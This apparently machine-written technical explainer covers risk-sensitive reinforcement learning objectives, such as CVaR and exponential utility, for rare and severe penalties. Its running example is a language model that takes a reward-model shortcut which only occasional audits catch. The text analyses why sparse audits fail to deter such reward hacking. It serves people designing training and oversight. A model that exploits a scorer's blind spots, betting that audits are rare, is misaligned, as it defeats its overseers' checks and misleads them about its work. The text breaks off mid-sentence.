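# Risk-sensitive objectives and rare, severe penalties in reinforcement learning

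## Why a learner may ignore a rare penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and reward. The system acts, receives a score for the result, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and large language models, nearly always with the goal of getting the highest average score. An average weights a rare disaster in proportion to its frequency. That may be less weight than the designer intended, and a learner that has encountered few disasters may give them even less. Risk-sensitive objectives replace the average with a quantity in which bad outcomes count for more. They are an obvious candidate when a learner ignores a severe but rare penalty, such as the fine for a shortcut that only an occasional audit catches. Whether they are the right remedy depends on why the learner ignored the penalty.

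### Training on the average

A policy determines how the system acts by giving each available action a probability in every situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response. A rollout is one sampled episode or response, and its return is the total reward it collects. Training on the average means looking for the policy with the highest average return.

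Nobody can compute that average exactly for a large system, so training works from samples. In the policy-gradient method, which Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) set out in simple form in *Beyond variance reduction*, the current policy produces some rollouts, and the algorithm subtracts from each return R a reference level b, the baseline. A common baseline is the policy's own current average. The difference R − b is the advantage, and it scales a push on the policy's parameters θ:

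θ ← θ + η × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of the action taken, ∇ log π(a) is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely, and η is the step size. The update makes an action more likely if it does better than the baseline and less likely if it does worse. With several rollouts, the algorithm averages their gradient estimates. Each estimate is unbiased, so the average approaches the true gradient as the number of rollouts from the same policy grows.

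The simplest policy has one adjustable score per option and a formula, the softmax, that turns the scores into probabilities. With this policy, a rollout that chooses option a changes that option's score by η × (R − b) × (1 − π(a)).

### A shortcut that pays until an audit finds it

Accurate checks take more resources than an automatic test or a learned reward model, so a designer may use one of those to score every rollout and reserve a careful check for a small random share. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. A reward model scored every response, and a more trustworthy "gold" score replaced that score with a probability as low as 0.02. When this happened, the system also penalized the response if the reward model's score exceeded the gold score by more than a set tolerance.

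A simplified version of the problem has three options. Abstaining gives a reward of 0, honest work gives 1, and a shortcut gives 2 if it isn't caught. An audit catches a shortcut with probability p = 0.02 and reduces its reward to 2 − F, where F is the penalty.

| Option | Usual return | Return when caught | Average if F = 30 | Average if F = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
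| Honest work | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 2 | 2 − F | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The shortcut yields 1 more than honest work before any fine, and its expected fine is p × F. With p = 0.02, honest work has the higher average return only if 0.02 × F exceeds 1, so F must be greater than 50.

Suppose training ends with a policy that takes shortcuts. With F = 30, the fine is too small to deter them. The policy maximizes the objective it was trained on, and more data or a better algorithm would only make the learner choose the shortcut more reliably. The designer has to change the problem, either by raising the fine or the audit rate (which the economist Gary Becker treated as substitutes) or by adopting an objective that gives a fine more weight than its expected value.

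With F = 60, taking the shortcut is a mistake under the risk-neutral objective. Honest work earns 1 and the shortcut averages 0.8, so a learner that maximised the true average would work honestly. A learner that still takes the shortcut underweights the fine, acting as if it were less likely or smaller than it is.

The two cases look alike from the outside. Calculating which one applies requires knowing the size of the shortcut's gain in the same units as the fine, which a designer may not know outside a toy example. The distinction still matters when choosing a fix, because changing the objective addresses a small fine directly but an underweighted fine at best indirectly.

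Average scores will not reveal the problem either. In *Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 50 objects, some very common and most of them rare. One agent scored almost perfectly when the objects appeared as often as in training, but acted correctly less than 60% of the time on the ten rarest. The parallel is loose because these were rare situations rather than rare outcomes of a familiar action, but an average weights both by how often they occur.

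### What small samples leave out

From here on, F = 60. If a learner samples the shortcut 8 times, the chance that it meets no audit is 0.98⁸, or about 0.85. Its average reward is then 2. With one or more audits, the average is −5.5 or lower, so a sample of eight can never give the true value of 0.8.

Larger samples help slowly. In 64 trials of the shortcut, the probability of no audit is 0.27 and the probability of exactly one is 0.36. Even with one audit, the sample average is 2 − 60/64, or about 1.06, which is still above the pay for honest work. A learner that went by the sample average would therefore prefer the shortcut 63% of the time after 64 trials, and about 22% of the time after a thousand. Because the fine of 60 is only modestly above the threshold of 50, it takes a great many observations of a 2% event to detect the difference.

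Current training of language models often works with small groups. The algorithm samples several responses to one prompt and compares each return with the group's average. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derived the probability that such a group changes the policy while containing no example of some rare kind of rollout. They had rare correct answers in view, but the algebra carries over to rare fines. If the rare kind has probability τ, and the broader class to which it belongs has probability μ, a group of N qualifies with probability

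(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The subtracted terms remove the groups in which all returns are equal, since these give no learning signal. Suppose the policy splits evenly between honest work and shortcuts, with μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01. Then in 92% of groups of eight, honest rollouts are compared with unpunished shortcuts and have lower returns. This happens in 49% of groups of two, because about half of the pairs are ties, and in 53% of groups of 64. The middle sizes are the worst, which is the pattern Plyusov and colleagues describe for rare correct answers.

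A rare penalty is easier to learn from when the shortcut it punishes is much the same across all prompts, because the model can pool evidence from them. Wang and colleagues drew 8 samples for each of 64 prompts at every update, or 512 rollouts, so an audit rate of 0.02 gives about ten audits per update. For a shortcut common to all the prompts, the effective sample is 512 rather than 8. The model can't pool evidence across all prompts in this way if the shortcut works only on an unusual type of prompt.

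### Right on average, wrong for most of the run

The gradient is still unbiased. With the baseline at 1, the reward for honest work, an unpunished shortcut has an advantage of +1 and a fined one has an advantage of −59. Fifty shortcuts include, on average, 49 of the first kind and one of the second, so their advantages sum to −10 and the net update discourages the shortcut, as the true averages require. But half the time the first fine arrives only after 34 or more unpunished shortcuts, each of which has already moved the policy towards taking more.

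How much harm this does depends on the step size. If steps are tiny, the policy barely moves in fifty episodes and the pushes cancel as they should. If steps are large, the policy may be taking shortcuts almost exclusively by the time the fine comes, and the factor 1 − π(a) then shrinks the fine's effect. At a shortcut probability of 0.5, the fine lowers the shortcut's score by 29.5 step sizes, but at 0.99 it lowers it by only 0.59. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows more generally that if no advantage exceeds B in size, the expected size of the update to an option's score is at most 2Bπ(1 − π). This bound approaches zero when the policy almost always or almost never takes the option. Near the all-shortcut policy, the gradient still points the right way, but it is so weak that a finite run can end before it has had any effect.

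Recency makes matters worse in learners that keep a running estimate of each option's value. The usual rule is

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest return,

with a fixed weight w between 0 and 1. As Spektor and Wulff (2021) explain in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, a constant w inevitably favours recent outcomes. Start the shortcut's estimate at 2 and let one fine strike. With w = 0.9 the estimate collapses to −52, but two unpunished outcomes bring it back above 1, and the shortcut again looks better than honest work. With w = 0.1 the recovery takes 18 outcomes, while the next fine is on average 50 away. So even the patient learner spends most of its time preferring the shortcut. A smaller w would cure this, at the price of slower learning about everything else.

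### Options the policy stops trying

A policy learns only from the rollouts it samples. As it takes shortcuts more often, it produces fewer rollouts without them, and eventually a batch may contain none to compare the shortcuts with.

Chance alone can start the drift. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated group-based training on 300 possible responses, including two sets of correct responses that earned the same reward. With groups of 8, 16 or 32 rollouts, one set fell below one expected sample per group in 832 of 900 runs (92.4%). It rose back above that level within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs. Losing one set did not lower average reward, whereas honest work at F = 60 has a true advantage that favors its recovery. But that advantage is only 0.2 per rollout,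 and the policy receives it only when it samples honest work.

Whether a learner can permanently stop trying an option depends on the algorithm. Chung and colleagues studied a choice between two options with fixed rewards of 1 and 0, using natural policy gradient, a variant that in effect divides each update by the probability of the action taken. With a baseline of −1, even the worthless option earns a positive advantage whenever the policy samples it. Out of 100 runs at each of three increasing step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 settled on the worthless option. The rewards had no noise, so these failures came from the policy's own sampling, through what Chung and colleagues call a vicious cycle of bad updates and worse policies. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows more generally that, with positive probability, natural policy gradient samples one inferior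 action so many times in a row that it never tries the others again.

Chung and colleagues also proved that the plain policy gradient converges in the two-option problem, and that natural policy gradient converges if every action keeps a high enough probability of being selected. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that using the policy's own average return as the baseline can ensure convergence to the best policy even for natural policy gradient, though its explanation of why this works assumes that rewards are not random. Permanent lock-in is therefore an avoidable defect of particular algorithms, but slow recovery is harder to avoid.

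### The opposite error

A learner that stops trying things can also become too cautious. If an option's first results happen to be bad and the learner drops it, no later experience corrects the impression, whereas after good first results the learner continues and finds out how good the option really is. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on even a cold one. They offered it as an alternative explanation for behaviour that others attribute to risk aversion.

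Denrell (2024) showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner can underestimate an option just by sampling it less often after disappointing results, even if it never avoids the option completely. In his example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Ten new observations dilute a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while one new observation shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. Across learners, the mean final average is −0.141, even though every observation is accurate and the learner only averages them. The bias fades as samples accumulate.

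Audits can make some learners too optimistic about shortcuts and others too pessimistic. Suppose each learner tries 8 shortcuts with a fine of F = 60, stops if any of them is fined, and otherwise tries 92 more. The 85% who continue end with an average estimate of about 0.9, close to the true value of 0.8. The 15% who stop are left with an average estimate of about −6. The mean estimate over all learners is −0.14, which is far too pessimistic, although the 85% were too optimistic just after their first 8 trials.

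If the abandoned option is a shortcut, the designer may welcome the pessimism. The pessimism is harmful when the option was worth having, such as attempting a difficult task that went badly the first time. A remedy that gives rare losses more weight will tend to make the learner less likely to ignore a rare penalty, but more likely to abandon a worthwhile option.

### People and language models

Psychologists found a similar split in human choices, depending on how people learned the odds. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 100 students faced a set of simple gambles. Half read the payoffs and probabilities, while the other half pressed buttons to sample outcomes for as long as they liked before choosing. One problem, which closely resembles a rare fine, offered a certain loss of 3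 or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, but 72% of those who had sampled took it, compared with 36% of those who had read the description. People behaved as if they overweighted the rare loss when they read about it and underweighted it when they learned from experience, a difference now known as the description–experience gap.

Small samples account for much of it. The median participant drew only 15 times per problem, and on average across the problems, 78% of participants saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem just described, all 12 participants who had seen fewer losses than expected gambled, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recency also contributed. The later half of a person's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, while the earlier half predicted 59%. Spektor and Wulff reanalysed experiments in which a risky option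 occasionally lost 20 points, and found that people differed sharply. About a third based their choices on the last one or two outcomes and returned to the risky option almost immediately after a loss.

People can underweight a rare event in their choices even when they overestimate its probability. In *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019) found participants who overestimated the probability of a loss that had a 15% chance of occurring, yet still took the gamble more than half the time. Most seemed to think they could predict when the loss would come.

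Researchers have given language-model agents the same kind of task, with past outcomes listed in the prompt and the model's parameters fixed. These experiments test how a trained model responds to a history of penalties, so they are only indirect evidence of how penalties affect training. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose 100 times between a sure 0 and a risky option that paid 1 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise. The models chose the risky option, which loses 0.1 on average, in 74% to 90% of trials, depending on the model and the format of the history. People chose it in 71%. Each agent also saw what the other option would have paid, so the hot stove effect could not have contributed much. The main cause appears to have been extreme reliance on the most recent outcomes. Across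 all tasks, 78% to 91% of the models' choices matched those of a player who considers only the last round, and two rounds after a loss of 10 the models were mostly choosing the risky option again.

That finding did not hold for newer models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models on gambles presented either in words or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The leading models trained for mathematical reasoning, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, stayed close to choosing the option with the higher expected payoff, even when they had only the list. Conversational models' choices differed greatly between the two formats, and with lists most of these models appeared to overweight small probabilities, the reverse of the 2025 result. The curves used to estimate this weighting fit the conversational models' choices poorly, so its direction is uncertain.

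## Conditional value-at-risk: training on the worst outcomes

When the fine is 30, a learner that maximises its average return is right to take the shortcut. Many researchers conclude that the average is the wrong target when losses are rare and severe. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, are concerned with driving, robotic surgery and finance. Gains can offset losses in an average, so a car that saves a few seconds on every trip but occasionally crashes can score better than one that never crashes. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, make this objection to safety training that limits a language model's expected harmfulness, because good responses can offset toxic ones. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, add that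 even a small probability of severe harm may be unacceptable in medical or legal advice.

On this view, the designer should have the learner maximise something else, and the most popular candidate is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR.

### The average of the worst outcomes

The α-quantile of a return, known in finance as value-at-risk, is the smallest value x for which the return is x or lower with probability at least α. Luo and Delage (2026) point out in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that it doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes further down the tail are, so it would make a poor target by itself. For example, the shortcut's 0.1-quantile is 2 whether the fine is 30 or 30,000, because audits catch only 2% of shortcuts.

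CVaR is the average return over the whole of the worst fraction α. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary average, and a smaller α means more caution. Many papers define it as the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile, which is correct when returns vary continuously but fails for fines. Every shortcut returns 2 or less, so that definition would give back the plain average of 1.4. The correct calculation fills the worst tenth exactly, with the 2% of shortcuts that are fined and another 8% that are not:

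(0.02 × (−28) + 0.08 × 2) / 0.1 = −4.

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, use a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev that handles both cases:

CVaR(R) = the maximum over b of { b − E[max(b − R, 0)] / α }.

Here b is a threshold, and the expectation E is the average shortfall below it. Setting b to the α-quantile always gives the maximum. For the shortcut, the α-quantile is 2 and the average shortfall is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, so the formula again gives 2 − 0.6/0.1 = −4.

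CVaR can also be defined using an imaginary adversary who may change the probabilities of the outcomes, but may not multiply any of them by more than 1/α. CVaR is the lowest average return the adversary can produce. At α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of an audit from 0.02 to 0.2, which lowers the shortcut's average return to 2 − 0.2 × 30 = −4. Honest work returns 1 whatever the adversary does, so it has the higher CVaR.

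Wang, Kallus and Sun credit Chow and colleagues (2015) with proving a version of this equivalence for multi-step problems, in which the adversary perturbs how the environment responds to actions. The equivalence gives the holders of this view a second argument, because a policy with a good CVaR at α = 0.1 keeps a good average even if audits are ten times as frequent as in training. Chow and colleagues also built a planning method on the equivalence, but Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* that others have since found counterexamples to its use for choosing actions.

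The value of the shortcut falls quickly as α shrinks, while honest work stays at 1:

| α | Audit counts as if p were | Shortcut if F = 30 | Shortcut if F = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.033 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −4 | −10 |
| 0.02 or less | 1 | −28 | −58 |

With F = 30, any α below 0.6 makes honest work the better choice. At α = 0.1, the ranking is the same as an average would give with a fine of 300. Once α is at or below the audit probability, only the worst case counts, so any fine above 1 deters the shortcut, whether audits catch 2% of shortcuts or half of them.

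### From the objective to an update

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, worked out how to train a policy on this objective from samples. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for N episodes.
2. Sort the returns from lowest to highest and take the one in position αN, rounded up, as the threshold v. This estimates the α-quantile.
3. Drop every episode with a return above v.
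4. For each remaining episode, multiply R − v by the direction that makes its actions more likely. Add up the results, divide by αN, and move the policy's parameters by that amount times the step size.

The threshold v replaces the baseline b of the ordinary policy gradient. Any constant baseline gives the right ordinary gradient on average, but the CVaR gradient requires v to be the quantile, because changing the policy also changes which episodes belong to the tail. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary update to the worst αN episodes can produce an arbitrarily large error. Their own estimate is slightly biased because a quantile estimated from a sample is biased, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, and the method converges to a local optimum. The proofs assume continuous returns.

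Because v is the highest return that the algorithm keeps, R − v is never positive. The update therefore only pushes the policy away from bad episodes, and good episodes become more likely only as a result of that.

If an audit catches one shortcut in a batch of 100, with F = 30 and α = 0.1, the threshold is 2 and the fined rollout has R − v = −30. The algorithm divides this by 10 instead of 100, so the fine weighs ten times as much as it would in an average over the batch. If no audit catches a shortcut, which happens in 13% of batches of 100 and in most batches of eight, all returns equal 2 and the update is zero. The factor of 1/α can't correct this, because it only scales losses that were sampled.

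Changing the objective to CVaR still helps when a learner underweights the fine. At F = 60, a learner using sample averages still preferred the shortcut 63% of the time after 64 trials. A learner that calculates CVaR at α = 0.1 from the same trials rejects the shortcut if they include even one fine, because that lowers the shortcut's estimated value to about −7. It prefers the shortcut only if it has seen no fine, which has a probability of 27%. With only eight trials, the objective makes no difference, because a single fine is enough to deter either learner.

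A batch without fines can also do harm. Suppose a batch contains 95 shortcuts and five honest rollouts, again with α = 0.1. In 15% of such batches, no audit catches a shortcut, so there are no fines. The tenth-lowest return is then 2, and only the honest rollouts fall below it, so the update moves the policy away from honest work.

### The price of a small α

Greenberg and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.05 as a common range for α. With 400 episodes per update and α = 0.05, the algorithm learns from 20 episodes and discards the other 380, which makes the gradient estimate noisy. A standard remedy is importance sampling, which samples bad episodes more often and gives each one less weight to compensate. Tamar and colleagues found that this clearly improved their results on Tetris.

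Some of the extra data needed to train on CVaR at small α is unavoidable. Wang, Kallus and Sun measured a learner's performance by its regret, the total over K episodes of the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy it used. For one-step problems with A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that for every learner there is a problem on which its regret is at least proportional to √(AK/α). Their proof compares an option that fails with probability α to one that fails with probability α − ε. Their CVaRs differ by ε/α, which is much larger than ε when α is small, but their outcomes are so similar that a learner needs many trials to tell them apart. The bound implies that cutting α to a tenth takes about ten times as many episodes to reach the same average gap.

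For problems with several steps and S possible states, the corresponding bound is √(SAK/α). Wang, Kallus and Sun matched it with an algorithm, but only for returns that vary continuously, and fines make returns jump. In *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, Chen (2026) proved that the same algorithm achieves this rate for discrete returns too. But other terms in the guarantee still grow as 1/α, and they dominate until the number of episodes reaches the order of 1/α². These guarantees cover only problems small enough for the learner to keep a record for every state. With several steps, the learner must also know the distribution of rewards from the start, and a learner facing unpredictable audits does not know it.

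### Blindness to success

Discarding good episodes does harm beyond wasting data, as Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated with a small navigation task, the Guarded Maze. An agent loses one point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching a target. The shortest path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points, 32 on average. Averaged over all crossings, the guard lowers the return by only 6.4 points, so the shortest path has the highest average return. In the worst 5% of crossings, the deduction averages about 76 points, and a longer path around the zone has the better CVaR at α = 0.05.

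The algorithm of Tamar and colleagues did not learn the long path. During training the agent took it in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%. In most updates, the agent had wandered through all of the worst episodes without meeting the guard or reaching the target. Each of these episodes had a return of −32, so R − v was zero for all of them and the policy stopped changing. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success.

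Their theorem concerns a policy whose worst fraction β of returns are all identical, with β larger than α. The probability that the algorithm escapes within n updates of N episodes each is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the probability of escaping in a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches make escape less likely because they give a more accurate estimate of the flat tail.

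Audits can produce the same trap. Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to abstain, do honest work or take the shortcut, and α = 0.1. Abstaining returns 0 and makes up a third of the rollouts, so the threshold is 0 and the algorithm drops every honest rollout. Fined shortcuts receive a large negative weight, so the policy gradually stops taking the shortcut. The update doesn't favour honest work over abstaining, so the policy can settle at doing each half the time. Its CVaR is then 0, although it would be 1 if the policy always did honest work.

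Greenberg and colleagues proposed a two-part remedy called CeSoR. Training starts with α = 1, the ordinary average, and α is lowered steadily until it reaches the target after 80% of training. Meanwhile, a separate sampler learns which conditions lead to low returns and produces them more often. In the maze, it makes the guard appear more often and increases the guard's penalty, and importance weights correct for the change. A fifth of the episodes still come from the original conditions, in case the dangerous conditions change as the policy does.

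In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when the two parts were combined. With the gradual schedule alone, it learned the short path because early training on the average return had favored it. When the agent trained only with the dangerous conditions, it continued to overlook the long path. In the combined method, the early phase let the algorithm learn from successful episodes, and the frequent guards kept the short path from appearing successful.

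In a driving test with a rarer hazard, the agent had to follow an erratic car as closely as it safely could for 30 seconds, and the leading car braked hard in about 4% of episodes. With α = 0.01, CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% relative to the other methods and avoided the rare collisions of a risk-neutral driver. The driver trained with plain CVaR stayed too far behind the leading car and did worse than the risk-neutral driver even on CVaR, the measure it was trained to improve. In a third task, assigning servers to user requests, the plain method ran eight servers at all times, while CeSoR normally ran five and added more when demand jumped.

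The excessive distance and the idle servers came from poor optimisation of the CVaR objective, since CeSoR scored better on that objective with less conservative behaviour. But CeSoR's success also depended on control over the hazards during training, which a designer has when setting the audit rate but not when waiting for real accidents.

### Using every episode

Later methods are meant to fix CVaR training without requiring control over the environment. Luo and colleagues combined an adjustable policy with a risk-neutral one. The risk-neutral policy can learn from all the episodes, and it keeps the returns in the tail from becoming nearly identical. The method suits tasks in which only a few states require caution, such as driving on a mostly empty road.

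In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode but reduce any return above a cap C to C, then maximise the average capped return. They proved that if C equals the α-quantile of returns under the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximises this average also has the best CVaR. The proof splits the outcomes into the worst fraction α and the rest. The worst fraction can contribute at most α times the best CVaR to the average, the rest can contribute at most (1 − α) × C, and the policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits.

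In the audit example the best policy works honestly, so the right cap is 1. An unpunished shortcut then earns 1 instead of 2. With F = 30, the capped shortcut averages 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−28) = 0.42 and abstaining earns 0, so honest work is best with a reward of 1. The cap also removes the main difficulty of learning from a rare fine. Unpunished shortcuts now earn no more than honest work, so a long run of them no longer pulls the policy towards the shortcut. Honest work also now has an advantage over abstaining, which removes the trap described above.

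This depends on choosing the cap well. Nobody knows the best policy's quantile in advance, so Mead and colleagues gradually move the cap towards the current policy's quantile, without letting it fall below a set minimum. A policy that always takes the shortcut has a 0.1-quantile of 2, so the cap will drift to 2 unless something else keeps it lower. A cap of 2 changes none of the returns, so the learner is again maximising the plain average, which favours the shortcut at F = 30.

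Mead and colleagues tested Return Capping on a harder version of the Guarded Maze, in which the agent loses a point for every step, not just the first 32. All six runs of Return Capping found the path with the best CVaR. Of six runs that applied PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, to the worst episodes only, two found that path, one took the short path and three never learned to reach the target. No run of plain CVaR training reached the target. In a betting game with an 80% chance of winning each bet, plain CVaR training learned to bet nothing, though careful betting had a higher CVaR at α = 0.2.

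In both mazes that Mead and colleagues tried, the agent took the short path when the minimum cap was set at its theoretically correct value and the long path when the minimum was lower. They suggest that with a high cap the agent finds the simpler short path early and stops exploring. In a simulated Moon landing, the setting that worked was the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, and training that policy first took another 400,000 steps.

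Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α to add a second estimate of CVaR to the usual one, with an adjustable weight. A learner can improve its estimate of a quantile step by step from what happens next, much as ordinary reinforcement learning improves an estimate of average return, so every episode contributes. This requires a model of the quantiles of future returns, a tool from distributional reinforcement learning. The level of caution also has to change within an episode as rewards accumulate, which reflects the time inconsistency that complicates CVaR over many steps.

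Luo and Delage's method quickly and reliably learned the cautious path over ten runs on a maze. Plain CVaR training failed, and Return Capping earned high returns but did not take the cautious path in every run. The comparison may be unfair to Return Capping, because Luo and Delage appear to have given it the theoretically correct cap, which had done badly in mazes before. In a landing task and a balancing task, the new method was again the only one that earned high returns and consistently avoided the risky region. It is not yet known whether its quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point, but the designer can fade them out during training and finish with the standard method.

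Most of the hazards in these newer tests were not rare. In the maze of Luo and Delage, every visit to the risky square added random noise, as likely to be good as bad, so any agent that went there learned about the risk at once. The guard in the harder maze appeared in a fifth of episodes. The tests show that the repairs overcome discarded data and flat tails, but they are much weaker evidence that the repairs work for a penalty that occurs 2% of the time.

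### CVaR in language models

Chaudhary and colleagues applied CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores a language model's responses and a penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting point. Training starts on whole batches, then gradually drops the highest-scoring responses until only the worst fraction α remains. The baseline comes from a learned value model instead of the quantile, so the convergence proof of Tamar and colleagues doesn't cover the method.

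The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One task was to complete film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. The risk-averse model was slightly less fluent. Its perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to a set of reference texts, was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for ordinary RLHF. The risk-averse model also scored better on two tests of toxic language, with 2.06 against 1.69 on one and 2.83 against 2.56 on the other. A single run with the larger GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

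The rise in average reward with a smaller α is surprising, because caution normally lowers the average. The worst responses in a batch probably came mainly from the most hostile prompts, so dropping the others concentrated training on hard cases, which can improve a model whether or not it becomes more risk-averse. An audit creates a different kind of tail, in which the same response to the same prompt sometimes earns 2 and sometimes −28.

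Liu and colleagues moved closer to that situation by applying CVaR to the possible responses to each prompt separately. Their main aim was to let a user choose α after training. The model receives α as an input along with the prompt, and a small additional network predicts the threshold b in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. They trained a 70-million-parameter model at five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at values in between, against models that the older method had trained for a single α. Higher scores are better:

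| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training at α = 0.9, which is nearly the ordinary average, produced much worse results in the tail on both tasks. On harmlessness, the model trained at α = 0.1 also did better over the worst 80% of responses. On sentiment it seemed to do worse, 0.79 against 0.89, although scores on that task varied by about 0.25 between runs. The adjustable model matched or slightly beat both fixed models while adding about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time. An untrained model with the risk level stated in its prompt had a harmlessness score of 0.98 over the worst 20% of responses.

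In both studies, an automatic model scored every response, so the training signal always included the worst ones. A fine that depends on an occasional audit would miss some of them.

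## Exponential utility: weights that grow with the size of the loss

Exponential utility gives every outcome a weight that rises smoothly as the return falls. CVaR, by contrast, ignores returns above the α-quantile and gives every outcome in the tail the same extra weight, however large the loss. Howard and Matheson applied exponential utility to decisions over many steps in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), and researchers were still publishing new learning algorithms for it in 2026.

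### A certain return as good as the gamble

A utility function describes how much a decision maker values each possible return. The exponential one is u(x) = (1 − e^(−kx))/k, where k above 0 is the strength of risk aversion. Its curve flattens as x rises and steepens as x falls, so losing 30 hurts more than gaining 30 helps. To get back to units of reward, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks which certain return would have the same utility as the gamble. The answer is the entropic objective:

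J(R) = −(1/k) × log E[exp(−kR)].

Papers disagree about the sign of the parameter, and many write β for −k.

A guaranteed return keeps its value, so honest work is worth 1 at every k. The shortcut is worth 2 − (1/k) × log(0.98 + 0.02 × e^(kF)).

| k | Shortcut if F = 30 | Shortcut if F = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.02 | 1.18 | −0.27 |
| 0.0325 | 1.00 | −1.50 |
| 0.1 | −1.23 | −20.0 |
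| 2 | −26.0 | −56.0 |

With F = 30, a learner with k = 0.02 is risk-averse but still prefers the shortcut. It prefers honest work once k exceeds about 0.0325.

For small k, expanding the exponential and then the logarithm gives approximately the average return minus k/2 times the variance. This approximation works well when returns vary moderately around their average, but poorly when there is a rare fine. The shortcut's variance at F = 30 is 0.02 × 0.98 × 30², or 17.64. The approximation gives 1.22 at k = 0.02, close to the true value of 1.18, but 0.52 at k = 0.1, where the true value is −1.23. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, prove that the omitted terms amount to at most half of the variance term if k is below 12 times the variance divided by the cube of the range of returns. For the shortcut, that limit is only 0.008, because a rare fine widens the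 range much more than it raises the variance.

As k grows, the shortcut's value approaches −28 + log(50)/k, and so falls towards −28, the return when caught. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that the objective always moves steadily from the average return to the worst-case return as k increases.

### An adversary who pays for each change

The adversary behind CVaR changes the probabilities for free, but may not multiply any of them by more than 1/α. The entropic objective has an adversary too. This one may choose any probabilities q for the outcomes that can occur, but pays for departing from the true probabilities p. The price is 1/k times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

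J(R) = the minimum over q of { E_q[R] + (1/k) × Σ q log(q/p) }.

A larger k lowers the penalty on the adversary's changes, so the adversary can do more damage. *Risk Sensitive MDPs* uses this equivalence to turn a control problem into a game against the adversary.

The adversary does best by multiplying each outcome's probability by exp(−kR) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With F = 30 and k = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of an audit by e³, or about 20, which raises its probability from 2% to 29%. The shortcut's average return falls to −6.72. The term that penalizes the adversary for changing the probabilities adds 5.49, which gives the −1.23 in the table.

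How much weight an audit gets therefore depends on the fine:

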